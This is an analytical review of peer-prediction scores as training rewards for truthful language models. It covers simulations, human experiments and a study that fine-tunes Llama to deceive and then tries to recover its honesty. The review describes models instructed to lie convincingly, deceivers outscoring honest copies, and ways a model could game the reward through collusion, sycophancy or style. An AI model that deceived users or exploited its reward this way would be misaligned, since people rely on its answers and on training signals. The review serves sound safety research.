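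They present the results as box plots and base their conclusions on the ranking. Truthful reporting was most robust under the CA mechanism and under the logarithmic peer truth serum, which rewards a report with the log of how much more common it is among an agent's peers than in the whole population. But the result for the truth serum assumes an unlimited number of peers for every essay. With three peers, which is more typical of a course, the truth serum did worse, even though the simulation tested it against fewer untruthful strategies.

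A version of the CA mechanism that rewards only exact matches gave very uneven results, because graders can gain by merging grades that they often confuse. In one three-grade example, truthful graders earn about 0.18, graders who merge the two lowest grades earn about 0.24, and almost every starting mixture of strategies led to merging. Under the general CA mechanism, both strategies earn 0.24, and the population became truthful only because the simulation subtracts a tiny amount from the reward for untruthful strategies that use the signal. Shnayder and colleagues justify this deduction by arguing that being truthful is simpler for people. A language model's reward includes no such deduction unless a developer adds one, although a KL penalty could have a similar effect if the model starts out truthful.

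The fitted models also treat the grades that students submitted as their honest signals. Even where truthful reporting earns a higher reward, the difference may be small. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated mechanisms on three million assessments and found that graders gained relatively little from effort under any of them, because peers often disagreed. Rewards varied least under the CA mechanism.

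### How the list of strategies affects the result

The simulations leave out strategies in which everyone relabels the signals. If the binary example includes agents who flip their signals, half of all random starting mixtures lead to flipping under the CA mechanism.

Adding a shared cue has a similar effect. Truthful answering wins from every random starting mixture when the only alternatives are constant answers, but from only 37.5 percent of them when some agents answer according to the question's word count and none flip their answers.

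A language model does not start from a random mixture of strategies, and if it is already mostly truthful, truth is more likely to prevail than these percentages suggest. But it also has far more strategies available than the eight or so in the simulations, and it can produce new combinations of words and style during training, whereas in replicator dynamics a strategy that nobody follows can never appear. The simulations are therefore better evidence that a score is fragile than that it is safe, since a language model can also find any simple constant answers that displace truth in them.

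Language models also have finer-grained beliefs than the reports they are allowed to give. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies agents who receive a signal on a continuous scale and give one of two answers, depending on whether the signal is above a threshold. The threshold drifts slowly towards the best response, so an equilibrium is useful only if it is stable.

Suppose two graders' signals follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, and each grader answers "good" if her signal is above a threshold. Under plain agreement, the best response to a peer with threshold $\tau$ is a threshold of $\tau/0.6$. If both thresholds are zero, neither grader gains by changing hers, but any small departure from zero grows as the graders respond to each other, until both give the same answer whatever their signals. Under the CA mechanism, the best response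 is $\tau/3$, so the thresholds return to zero.

That is stable, but it may not be what the designer wanted. A developer might ask a model to call an answer correct only if it is at least 90 percent confident. If the model's confidence is above some lower level for half of the answers, the CA mechanism in this example moves the model's threshold towards that level. The model then stops following its instructions, though its reports remain informative.

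### The simulations behind the convergence theorem

Feng and colleagues simulated pairs of individual learners under the CA mechanism. For each learning algorithm, they ran 400 repetitions of 800 questions. The algorithms included two versions of Hedge (also called multiplicative weights) and follow the leader, which always picks the strategy with the highest total so far. They also tested follow the perturbed leader with random noise of up to 2, 4 or 8 points.

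The last algorithm, epsilon-greedy, sometimes picks a strategy at random and otherwise picks the best one so far. The chance of a random pick was $1/(n+1)^2$ after $n$ questions, so each run had fewer than two random picks on average. It was the only algorithm tested that the theorem does not cover.

Less exploration could help the agents converge sooner. More pairs converged with noise of up to 4 than with noise of up to 8, but removing the noise did not necessarily improve on noise of up to 2. Follow the leader also did well, although it does not guarantee low regret in general.

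The current revision of the paper acknowledges two faults in these simulations. The paper originally listed probabilities of 0.4 for each kind of match and 0.2 for each kind of mismatch, which add up to 1.2. The program drew two 0s with probability 0.4 and each of the other three combinations with probability 0.2. Two 1s were therefore no more likely than either kind of mismatch, which breaks the theorem's assumption that both kinds of match are more likely than either kind of mismatch. Truthful reports are still rewarded with these signals, but the average reward is only 0.08 per question, about half of what it would be if the listed probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1.

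The other fault is in the plotted statistic. For each question, it shows the share of agents who use their final strategy from that question to the end and whose partner finishes with the same one. That strategy may be to answer 1 every time. The statistic's definition also means that the curves can never fall, and at question 800 two agents who picked strategies at random would count as converged a quarter of the time.

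The learners the theorem covers probably rarely reached lasting agreement on constant answers, because constant answers never build up a lead. But the plots do not distinguish runs that ended in truthful, flipped or constant answers. Feng and colleagues kept the original figures and describe them as illustrations, not as a check of the theorem. The full set of simulations took about seven minutes, so a corrected version would be quick to run.

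We would learn little about language models even from corrected simulations, because the simulated agents differ from language models in the same ways as the agents in the theorem do.

### Reinforcement-learning agents

A brief literature search found no simulation from 2023 to 2026 that trained Q-learning or policy-gradient agents on peer-prediction payments. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. The closest work is Chen and colleagues' game between discriminators, which does not update the models' weights.

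Agents who see only their own rewards may take much longer to learn to answer truthfully, so the missing simulations would be informative. Suppose two agents normally answer 1 but choose one of the four strategies at random in a tenth of the rounds. Each then tries answering truthfully in 2.5 percent of rounds, and both try it together about once in 1,600 rounds. When only one tries it, the average reward under the CA mechanism is zero. With the 800 questions that Feng and colleagues used, the two agents would often never try it together, so they couldn't discover that doing so is rewarded.

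### Paid players who could adapt

People quickly found profitable alternatives to telling the truth. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a repeated game about Halloween sweets. In each round, a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears, with a 20 percent chance of M&M's at a type A house and a 70 percent chance at a type B house. A clown then asks the children what they received and pays them according to their claims.

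The players knew these probabilities and the payment rule. They could not talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the other players' earlier claims. The instructions made clear that false claims were acceptable. Players received a dollar for taking part and a bonus equal to their average payment over 20 rounds, or 30 in one version.

Four versions used peer-prediction payments. In the two three-player versions, each payment depended on whether the player's claim matched that of one randomly chosen peer. In the two four-player versions, it depended on the claims of all three peers, and players earned the most by agreeing with exactly two of them.

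| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are truthful | Pay if all always claim the same | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended with all truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| 3 players, both sweets pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 4 players, identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% on a split of fixed claims, 11% on near-random claims | none |
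| 4 players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% on M&M's | none |

Gao and colleagues inferred players' strategies from their claims using a hidden Markov model, in which each player follows one of a few unobserved strategies and occasionally switches. A simpler method, searching for runs of claims consistent with one strategy, gave almost the same results.

When both sweets paid equally, 32 percent of players began by telling the truth. Nearly all of those who later switched began claiming gummy bears every time. Players said in an exit survey that they had coordinated on gummy bears because they are the slightly more common sweet, at 55 percent. Replicator dynamics predicts the same outcome. Under this rule, truth-telling spreads only when about 85 percent of players are truthful, if the rest always claim gummy bears.

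Making identical claims unprofitable stopped most players from coordinating on them, but it did not make the players truthful. Under the third rule, more than half of the players made nearly random claims, perhaps because they could not work out which claims would pay. Under the fourth rule, 26 percent ended up always claiming M&M's, and players earned slightly more on average than they would have if everyone had been truthful.

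In a fifth version, people played alone for a fixed 90 cents per round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. Under the first, third and fourth rules, only 15 to 20 percent did so. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than acting strategically. The players in this game saw their sweets directly, so lying saved them no effort.

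This is the human experiment that most resembles training, because players received repeated rewards and could change what they did. It shows that players who start out truthful can switch to a constant answer within 20 rounds when the constant answer pays more. But none of the payment rules subtracted agreement across different tasks, so the experiment does not test the CA mechanism. The players also knew the payment rule, whereas a language model in training is usually not given a description of its reward.

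### Experiments with other scores

Other experiments gave more favourable results. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) tested a bonus scheme called the Peer Truth Serum on Mechanical Turk. According to Shnayder and colleagues, simple scores encouraged effort in that study and workers did not seem to coordinate on uninformative answers, possibly because they had so many answers to choose from. Free-form text allows even more possible answers, but copies of a language model share default phrases that could make coordination easy.

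Some later experiments used scores calculated from answers to many tasks. *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2015) describes a mechanism that pays workers for matching a peer but pays less for answers that are popular across tasks. This reduces the incentive to give a common answer instead of an honest but unusual one. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, the mechanism induced more truthful behaviour than an earlier one by Radanovic and Faltings (p = 0.02). The experiment compared two peer-prediction scores, so it doesn't show whether either does better than a fixed payment.

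Radanovic and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, did include a fixed payment. Their score for a report $\hat{x}$ when the peer reports $\hat{y}$ is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\mathbb{1}[\hat{x} = \hat{y}]}{R(\hat{x})} - 1\right)$$

where $R(\hat{x})$ is how often that report occurs across all tasks and $\alpha$ sets the size of the payment. In the binary example, two truthful agents earn $0.6\alpha$ on average and two agents who always answer 1 earn nothing. When $R$ comes from only one other task besides the one being scored, the score is equivalent to that of Dasgupta and Ghosh.

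They tested it on students in an artificial-intelligence course at EPFL, a university in Switzerland. The students graded one another's quizzes using the correct solutions and earned bonus points towards their own grades. Three groups rotated through three schemes for awarding the points, one scheme per quiz. The researchers then compared the grades the students gave with those the teaching assistants gave.

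| Payment scheme | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task score | 16 | 6.88% |
| Plain agreement with a peer | 16 | 10.48% |
| Fixed bonus | 14 | 11.98% |

The multi-task score did better than plain agreement (p = 0.026) and the fixed bonus (p = 0.0497). Those two schemes did not differ significantly from each other. The samples were small, and neither significant result would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.017.

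The students also used each scheme on only one quiz, so they had little time to discover a better strategy than honest grading, unlike the players in the Halloween game. They may have improved because they worked more carefully, since checking a solution takes effort and a fixed bonus does not reward it. The closest equivalent in a language model would be longer or more careful reasoning before it answers. The experiment offers some evidence that a multi-task score can encourage such care, but it does not test whether the benefit would last through thousands of rounds of optimisation.

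## Training a language model on a peer-prediction score

Qiu and colleagues trained a language model to give false answers, then tried to undo the effect by training it on a peer-prediction score. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### The training run

The model was Llama-3.1-8B. Its 37,079 questions covered 85 domains and came from existing benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and the mathematics set MATH. Qiu and colleagues reworded the multiple-choice questions to require free-text answers. They used the answer keys only to measure accuracy, and they split the questions in half to test each model on questions it had not trained on.

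The run had four steps.

1. They fine-tuned Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers written by a model. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

2. Four copies of Llama answered the questions. One copy had instructions to give false but extremely convincing answers. A model then removed any caveats or admissions that might give the deception away.

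3. SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth the size of Llama, acted as the only expert. Its weights stayed frozen, and its predictions supplied the log-ratio scores.

4. They paired high-scoring with low-scoring answers to the same question and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs, using DPO and LoRA.

That is at least three pairs per question on average, so the copies must have answered many questions more than once.

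The third step is demanding for a very small model because the expert's prompt contains seven answers before the one it has to predict, and each can be up to 512 tokens long. In another task, Qiu and colleagues gave SmolLM fewer examples because it can process only fairly short prompts. When the answers were long, the expert may not have been able to use everything in its prompt.

### How much accuracy came back

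Llama answered 50.8 percent of the questions correctly before any of this training. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, after deceptive training of three lengths and at the best point of the recovery that followed. The paper's chart has numbers for only one of the three recovery methods, apparently peer prediction.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deception | Best accuracy after recovery | Share of the loss regained |
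|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2 | 43.2 | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues write that training recovered most of the drop, which is generous for a recovery of between a half and three-fifths. The gains are too large to be explained by the chance selection of test questions. With about 18,500 questions in each half, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.4 points, though this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

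Recovery started slowly and then levelled off. The model with the most deceptive training was still at 34.4 percent accuracy after 400 steps, reached 41.2 after 1,600 and 43.1 after 3,200, and gained almost nothing from another 3,200. If the reference policy was the deceptive model that training started from, as is usual, DPO's built-in KL penalty is one likely reason accuracy levelled off. It would also explain why the more heavily damaged models levelled off at lower accuracies.

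### The comparison with judges

Qiu and colleagues also tried replacing the peer-prediction score with ratings from a language model judge. The judge read a few sample ratings written by GPT-4o, then rated each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. They used two judges, SmolLM-135M and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and trained on pairs chosen by each judge's ratings. They report that peer prediction did better than either judge, even though Mistral is about 50 times the size of the peer-prediction expert. They plot the judges' results but do not give the numbers.

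This comparison is useful because the training method was the same and only the choice and order of the pairs differed. But the smaller judge, with 135 million parameters, was a weak baseline. In a separate test, a judge from the same family with 360 million parameters gave both honest and deceptive answers average ratings above 9 in every domain, and the smaller judge is unlikely to be more discerning. If most answers receive a 10, the highest and lowest ratings among four answers are often tied, so the pairs are close to random.

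Mistral is a stronger point of comparison, though it too is smaller than the model being trained. The comparison leaves out two obvious alternatives, which are to have the original Llama judge the answers or to take a majority vote among the four copies. Qiu and colleagues argue that voting does not work for free-form answers and cannot break a tie between two participants. But this experiment had four participants, and its questions came with rules for checking a final answer, so a program could have compared the final answers and selected the most common one.

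### Ordinary models

Qiu and colleagues say the same training has little effect on ordinary models such as Llama. They cite their accuracy chart, but every recovery run on its axis starts from a deceptively trained model. If they are right, the training did not harm a model that was already mostly honest, but did not make it noticeably more accurate either.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B as the expert instead of SmolLM. They compared ordinary Llama, a deceptively trained version, and two versions with 2,000 and 6,000 steps of peer-prediction training. Peer-prediction training raised the scores and deceptive training lowered them, so the gains did not depend entirely on quirks of SmolLM. The two experts, both small models, may still share a weakness, such as a bias toward answers in a familiar format.

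If the score rose while accuracy hardly changed, the model may have learned to reason more clearly, or to write in a style that makes other answers easier to predict. If Qiu and colleagues scored all four versions together, the two peer-trained versions also served as targets for each other, and any habits they shared would have raised both their scores. Scoring each version against the same fresh set of answers would remove this effect.

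### How hard the training pushed

Qiu and colleagues conclude that peer prediction is robust against optimization pressure, by which they mean the tendency of training to find and exploit flaws in a reward. Their experiment applied fairly little of this pressure, because the training was offline and could not reward any new trick the model found. A stricter test would increase the pressure step by step and look for a point where accuracy falls while the score keeps rising.

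They add that the result is consistent with Theorem 2. A failed training run would have been equally consistent with it, because the pool was far too small for the theorem to apply and no agent in the experiment was responding to the others.

The peers' answers were fixed, so a collusive policy could not have emerged in this run. The expert was also fixed, so the run did not test whether an expert can keep up with a changing model. Only one participant in four was deceptive, whereas in tests on untrained models, described in the next section, the score began to favour deceivers once they made up half of a pool of four.

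Accuracy is a better measure of truthfulness here than usual, because the model lost accuracy by being trained on lies. Part of the recovery is probably a return to saying what it believes. But a model that had fully learned to lie would be right only by mistake, and this one still answered a third of the questions correctly after the longest deceptive training. The training may have damaged its reasoning as well as its honesty, in which case some of the recovery came from improved reasoning.

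A fairly simple test can separate the two. A model that has gone back to reporting its beliefs should also repeat the original model's mistakes. One could compare the recovered model's answers with the original's on the questions the original got wrong, using the agreement between two runs of the original as a benchmark.

The 512-token limit on answers may also have affected accuracy. It allows roughly 400 words, which is near the lower end of the typical length that Qiu and colleagues report. An answer cut off before its conclusion presumably counts as wrong, so a model could become more accurate simply by reaching its conclusion sooner.

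### Imitating the honest copies

According to Qiu and colleagues' description of the procedure, the deceptive model trained on answers from the four copies and not on its own. Three of the copies were ordinary Llama models, so many of the preferred answers showed the deceptive model how it wrote before it became deceptive. It probably still had the knowledge behind those answers, since LoRA leaves the original weights in place. The model may therefore have recovered by imitating them.

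This would work even if the score only distinguished the odd one out. Suppose each score contains normally distributed noise and the deceptive copy's expected score is one standard deviation below the others'. Its answer then comes last about 55 percent of the time and first about 7 percent of the time. Of the pairs that contain one honest and one deceptive answer, almost nine in ten rank the honest one higher. The expert can produce this result without identifying the correct answer or interpreting the question, as long as three of the texts resemble one another more than they resemble the fourth. If only the deceptive answers had their caveats removed, that may have made them easier to distinguish.

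Some recovery might even have been possible without any score. Imagine fine-tuning the deceptive model on answers drawn at random from the pool. Three-quarters of them come from honest copies, which should be right about 50.8 percent of the time. If the deceptive copy is right 20 percent of the time, a perfect imitator of the whole pool would reach an accuracy of

$$0.75 \times 50.8 + 0.25 \times 20 \approx 43.1 \text{ percent}$$

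With peer prediction, the most heavily damaged model reached 43.2 percent, but the least damaged one reached 47.9 percent. Random imitation could explain the higher figure only if the deceptive copy were right on 39 percent of the questions. This suggests that the score did distinguish better answers from worse ones, as does its reported advantage over the judges.

It is unclear whether the score did more than pick out the deceiver. One control would train on pairs in which a randomly chosen honest answer is always preferred to the deceptive one. This isn't a practical alternative, because it requires knowing which copy is deceptive, but it would measure how well a model can do by imitation alone. If the control matched peer prediction, ranking honest answers against each other would have added nothing.

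A second control would remove the deceptive copy, score the answers of four honest copies and train ordinary Llama on the resulting pairs. Any rise above 50.8 percent would have to come from the score ranking better answers higher or from further training in general, and training on randomly ordered pairs would show how much the further training contributes. All the recovered models stayed below 50.8 percent, so the evidence so far is that the score can help restore a behaviour the model already had.

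### Pairing an answer with itself

Another problem with the procedure as printed is that the pseudocode for the basic algorithm loops over all participants for both the source and the target, so the same participant can be both. Qiu and colleagues' count of $n^2m$ rounds, for $n$ participants and $m$ experts, also includes these self-pairs. The variant for Theorem 2 and the proofs of both theorems exclude them.

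In a self-pair, the expert reads an answer and then has to predict that same answer. With a correct expert, the average score is

$$I(A_s; A_s) = H(A_s)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A participant could raise this part of its score by adding random text. Theorem 1 would not detect the problem, because it allows only fixed functions of the personal answer, and these cannot increase entropy. A language model samples its words at random and has no such restriction.

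Self-pairs could have a very large effect on a single score. In one illustration of the method, the expert gives an answer a log-probability of −309 before seeing any source. If the expert then saw that answer and copied it perfectly, the self-pair would add 309 to the score. Scores between different participants in the illustration range from −16.4 to 14.8. A ranking that included self-pairs would mostly reward long and unusual answers.

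The self-pairs in the illustration are much smaller, at 4.7, 15.9 and 24.3, so either the expert did not copy the answers or the numbers are only examples. Including self-pairs still raises the score of one participant, Ruth, from 19.0 to 34.9 and that of another, Grace, from 9.5 to 33.8. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 9.5 to 1.1. If the training run followed the pseudocode, self-pairs may have decided which honest answer came first in many cases. Rerunning the scoring without self-pairs would show how many of the 120,000 pairs change.

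### Open work and later training runs

Qiu and colleagues leave open questions about collusion and about training all three roles jointly. They also leave open how peer prediction compares with debate between models and with simple measures of consistency. The comparison with consistency matters especially for the training run, because rewarding answers for agreeing with the other copies might have worked about as well.

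A brief literature search up to October 2026 found no independent replication of the run and no published review that examines it. The search did find one later project that uses online training, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). It applies GRPO to a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks.

In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer's information score is the log of its actual share minus the log of its predicted share, so answers that are more common than predicted score highest. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Both scores depend only on what the respondents report, so the Bayesian Truth Serum is a peer-prediction score, but it differs from the log-ratio score.

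The paper's own analysis describes two ways this reward can fail. Sycophancy can score higher than honesty, for example, if 90 percent of respondents have signals that support the user's view but everyone predicts an even split. A respondent who always gives the user's view then scores log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. One who reports her own signal scores 0.59 nine times out of ten and log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 otherwise, for an average of 0.37.

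Truth-telling does better than sycophancy on average over many questions. If only 10 percent of the signals on another question support the user, the sycophant scores −1.61 and the honest respondent still scores 0.37. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, so on the first question it makes the model more likely to give the user's view. A model that can tell when the user's opinion is popular could learn to echo it only then. The log-ratio score has the same weakness when a participant can guess her peers' answers from the wording of the question.

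The other failure occurs when all the answers in a group agree. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* shows that every answer then earns the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the update. A model that always agrees with the user would therefore never learn to stop. Online training on this reward needs some disagreement among the answers, but it tends to reduce that disagreement as the model becomes more consistent.

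### An experiment that would answer the question

To test how training changes a model, one would have to score the model's own answers as it changes. One could take ordinary Llama and a deceptively trained version, sample eight answers to each question from the current model, score them without self-pairs, and update the model with GRPO. The peers could be frozen honest copies or copies of the model in training. The expert could be frozen or keep learning to predict the current answers, with a reward separate from the participants'. The theory suggests that each combination of peers and expert has a different danger.

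| Peers | Expert | What could raise or keep the score without truthful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen and honest | Frozen | Text that makes up for the expert's poor first forecast |
| Frozen and honest | Still learning | False answers that follow a consistent pattern, which the expert learns to decode |
| Copies of the model | Frozen | The same answer or the same phrases every time |
| Copies of the model | Still learning | Shared relabelling, or a feature of the question that the expert cannot detect |

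Each run should continue well past the point where the score stops rising, and the runs should be repeated with several strengths of KL penalty. The experiment would also need comparison runs in which the reward is random, comes from a judge, or depends only on whether final answers agree. The runs with random reward would show the effect of further training alone.

The experiment should measure both accuracy on new questions and truthfulness, judged against the model's own beliefs as in MASK. It should include questions on which most copies share a misconception, like the circle puzzle, because an honest minority answer is the one most at risk on such questions. It should also track the length and variety of the answers.

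Replacing the peers and the expert after training would help distinguish the possible outcomes. A truthful model should keep most of its score when the expert is new and its peers are honest models it did not train with. A model that has exploited one expert's mistakes would lose its advantage when only the expert changes. If copies of a model have settled on a shared convention, their scores should fall sharply when each copy is scored against honest peers, provided the new expert has not learned the convention.

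A university laboratory could run the experiment. Qiu and colleagues report that scoring two models on 37,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 GPU-hours. A training run with 1,000 updates, 64 questions per update, eight answers per question and three peers would need ten to twenty times as many predictions. Scoring would therefore take very roughly 200 to 1,600 GPU-hours, or at most about two days on the 32-GPU cluster they used, and the updates would add to that. Using an expert as small as SmolLM would take considerably less compute.

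## Tests of the score on models that were not trained on it

Scoring fixed models shows which answers the reward would reinforce at the start of training. Qiu and colleagues ran many such tests, using two comparisons. One ranks the participants within a single run to test whether honest models outscore deceptive ones. The other tests whether one model would score higher if it switched between honesty and deception while the other participants' answers stayed the same.

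GRPO makes the second kind of comparison because it scores several answers from one model against the same peers. Qiu and colleagues' DPO run used the first kind because its preferred and rejected answers were chosen by ranking the participants.

The two can differ. Suppose four participants all know the correct answer to a four-option question. Honest participants give it, and each liar picks one of the three wrong options at random. A participant's score is the share of the other three whose answers match its own. Subtracting agreement across questions, as the CA mechanism does, would lower every score by 0.25 and leave the differences between scores unchanged.

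| Pool | Honest participant's score | Liar's score | Liar's gain from switching to honesty | Honest participant's gain from switching to lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 liar | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| 2 honest, 2 liars | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.56 | −0.11 |
| 1 honest, 3 liars | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

When three of the four participants lie, each liar outscores the honest one, who has no honest peer to match. A liar would still score higher by becoming honest, because there would then be an honest peer to match.

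The outcome also depends on how similar the lies are. Let $h$ be the probability that a model answers honestly and $q$ the probability that two lies coincide. Against a copy of itself, an honest answer matches with probability $h$ and a lie with probability $q(1 - h)$, so the reward favours honesty when

$$h > \frac{q}{1 + q}$$

With $q = 1/3$, as in the table, the model only has to be honest more than a quarter of the time. If all lies are the same, it has to be honest more than half the time. Copies of one model that follow the same instruction to deceive may well tell the same lie, the most plausible one.

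### Pools with one, two or three deceivers

Qiu and colleagues put four copies of Llama-3.1-8B in a pool and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. When Mistral-7B was the expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest copies. Once two of the four were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. Training a model with DPO on pairs ranked by those higher scores would have taught it to deceive.

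The result for the even split is more worrying because the deceivers were not in the majority. Each copy had one peer of its own kind and two of the other. If the score measured only similarity, and deceptive answers were no more alike than honest ones, the two sides would have tied. The deceptive answers must either have helped the expert predict each other unusually well, or have helped it predict honest answers more than honest answers helped it predict deceptive ones.

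SmolLM-360M gave better results as the expert. Honest copies scored higher in the even split too, and it was unclear which group scored higher only when there were three deceivers. With this expert, Qiu and colleagues also calculated how a participant's score would change if it switched between honesty and deception. In aggregate, honesty earned a higher score in all three pools. They conclude that a small expert can still detect deception when most participants are deceptive, but with three deceivers the switching comparison is the only evidence for this.

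An aggregate can hide cases in which a participant scores higher by lying. In the example with three liars, each liar gains 0.11 by becoming honest and the honest participant gains 0.33 by lying, so the gains cancel out. Qiu and colleagues report no switching results for Mistral, so switching to honesty may raise scores there as well. The two experts also come from different model families, so the difference between them may have little to do with size.

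The deceivers in these pools followed a fixed instruction and could not adapt to the score or to one another. Collusion learned in training could be harder to detect, because training would favour the lies that best match one another.

### Do weaker experts work better?

Qiu and colleagues' most surprising claim is that the score resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants, which they call inverse scaling. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. For each combination, Qiu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that uses a participant's score to predict whether it was honest. They measured the regression's cross-entropy loss, which is about 0.69 for random guessing and lower for better predictions.

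The loss fell as the size gap widened and as the pool grew from 2 to 16 participants. Language-model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the gains from switching instead of the raw scores.

It is hard to tell from these losses how well the score would work as a training signal. A regression can predict honesty just as well from scores that consistently favour liars, so one also has to check the direction of the fit. The loss also stayed above 0.5 with the 27-billion-parameter participants, which means the regression typically gave the correct label a probability of no more than about 60 percent.

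Qiu and colleagues explain inverse scaling with an analogy to a trial. The expert is a juror who has to predict what a defendant will say, and the source is an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out the answer alone and hardly needs the informant. A weaker juror relies on the informant, so honest testimony helps more and dishonest testimony does more damage.

But an expert too weak to follow an argument may respond only to its vocabulary or format, so a medium-sized expert would probably do best. A weak expert's first forecasts are also poor, which leaves a source more room to raise its score through style alone. An expert that separates existing honest and deceptive models well can therefore still be easy to exploit.

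### One honest and one deceptive model

In a more direct test of the claim, Qiu and colleagues paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the honest version scored higher, with a row for each expert and a column for each participant. The 90 percent confidence intervals extend at most one percentage point either way.

| Expert | SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
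|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 54 | 71 | 66 | 80 | 79 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67 | 67 | 74 | 76 | 80 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58 | 69 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 50 | 62 | 54 | 44 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 75 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B | 59 | 58 | 67 | 65 | 67 | 53 |

Honest answers usually score higher than deceptive ones, but the support for inverse scaling is weak. Experts smaller than the participants scored the honest version higher 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for experts of equal or greater size. Part of this difference comes from the two smallest participants, whose honest and deceptive versions were harder to tell apart on average and which were almost never scored by a smaller expert. Without those two, the averages are 73 and 68 percent.

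The highest figure, 81 percent, comes from an expert about five times the size of the participants, and the lowest, 44 percent, from one less than half their size. Qwen2.5-7B was the best expert on average and Qwen2.5-3B the worst, so size is a poor predictor of an expert's performance even within one model family. Qiu and colleagues sensibly advise developers to try several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. If a developer's real questions have no known answers, the expert chosen on easier questions must also work well on harder ones.

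There is a further puzzle, because the theory does not predict that honest answers should win in a pool of two. Each participant is scored on how much its answer helps the expert to predict the other's. If all the expert's forecasts come from one joint distribution, Bayes' rule makes the scores for answers $A$ and $B$ identical:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(B \mid A)}{\Pr(B)} = \log \frac{\Pr(A, B)}{\Pr(A)\Pr(B)} = \log \frac{\Pr(A \mid B)}{\Pr(A)}$$

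The earlier questions in the expert's prompt can create a small difference between the tied scores, and so can self-pairs if the tests included them. Apart from these effects, the honest version's lead must come from inconsistencies in the expert's forecasts.

Qiu and colleagues' slides begin with a different mechanism, in which Alice and Bob predict each other's answers. Alice can win if she is better informed, because she and Bob are separate forecasters. That advantage disappears when a single consistent expert makes both forecasts.

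Deceptive text may surprise the expert more at first, which would give the honest version more room to improve the forecast. The honest version would then win because of how its opponent writes. This effect would not help a model in online training, where all its answers to a question are scored against the same targets. The expert's first forecast is then the same for every answer and cancels out of the comparison, so only the forecast made after reading the source's answer matters. High win rates between two participants are therefore weaker evidence about online training than they appear.

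### Correct and incorrect answers

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. The participants were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for experts or judges of different sizes.

| Method | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
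| Peer prediction | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.195 | 0.046 | −0.042 | −0.160 |
| Consistency between answers | 0.041 | −0.023 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.151 |
| Language-model judge | 0.035 | −0.014 | −0.024 | 0.120 | 0.185 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction did best with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, and the two smaller experts did only half as well. This supports using a medium-sized expert more than it supports using the weakest one. The best peer-prediction result roughly matched that of a judge six times the size of the expert, but the 7-billion-parameter judge did better.

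All these correlations are modest. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a correlation of 0.195 means that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one about 61 percent of the time. For the largest judge, the figure is 64 percent. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to the statistic, which they say stays low even when the score separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly. That is an exaggeration unless extreme scores lower the correlation. A normally distributed score that perfectly separated two groups of equal size would have a correlation of about 0.8.

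The negative correlation for the largest expert means that incorrect answers scored higher on the whole. This can happen even when the correct answer scores higher on every question, because a correlation across all questions mixes the quality of an answer with the difficulty of its question. Suppose correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones 0 on easy questions, while on hard questions they score 5 and 4. If there are equally many easy and hard questions, and the models get 90 percent of the easy ones right and 10 percent of the hard ones, correct answers score 1.4 on average and incorrect ones 3.6.

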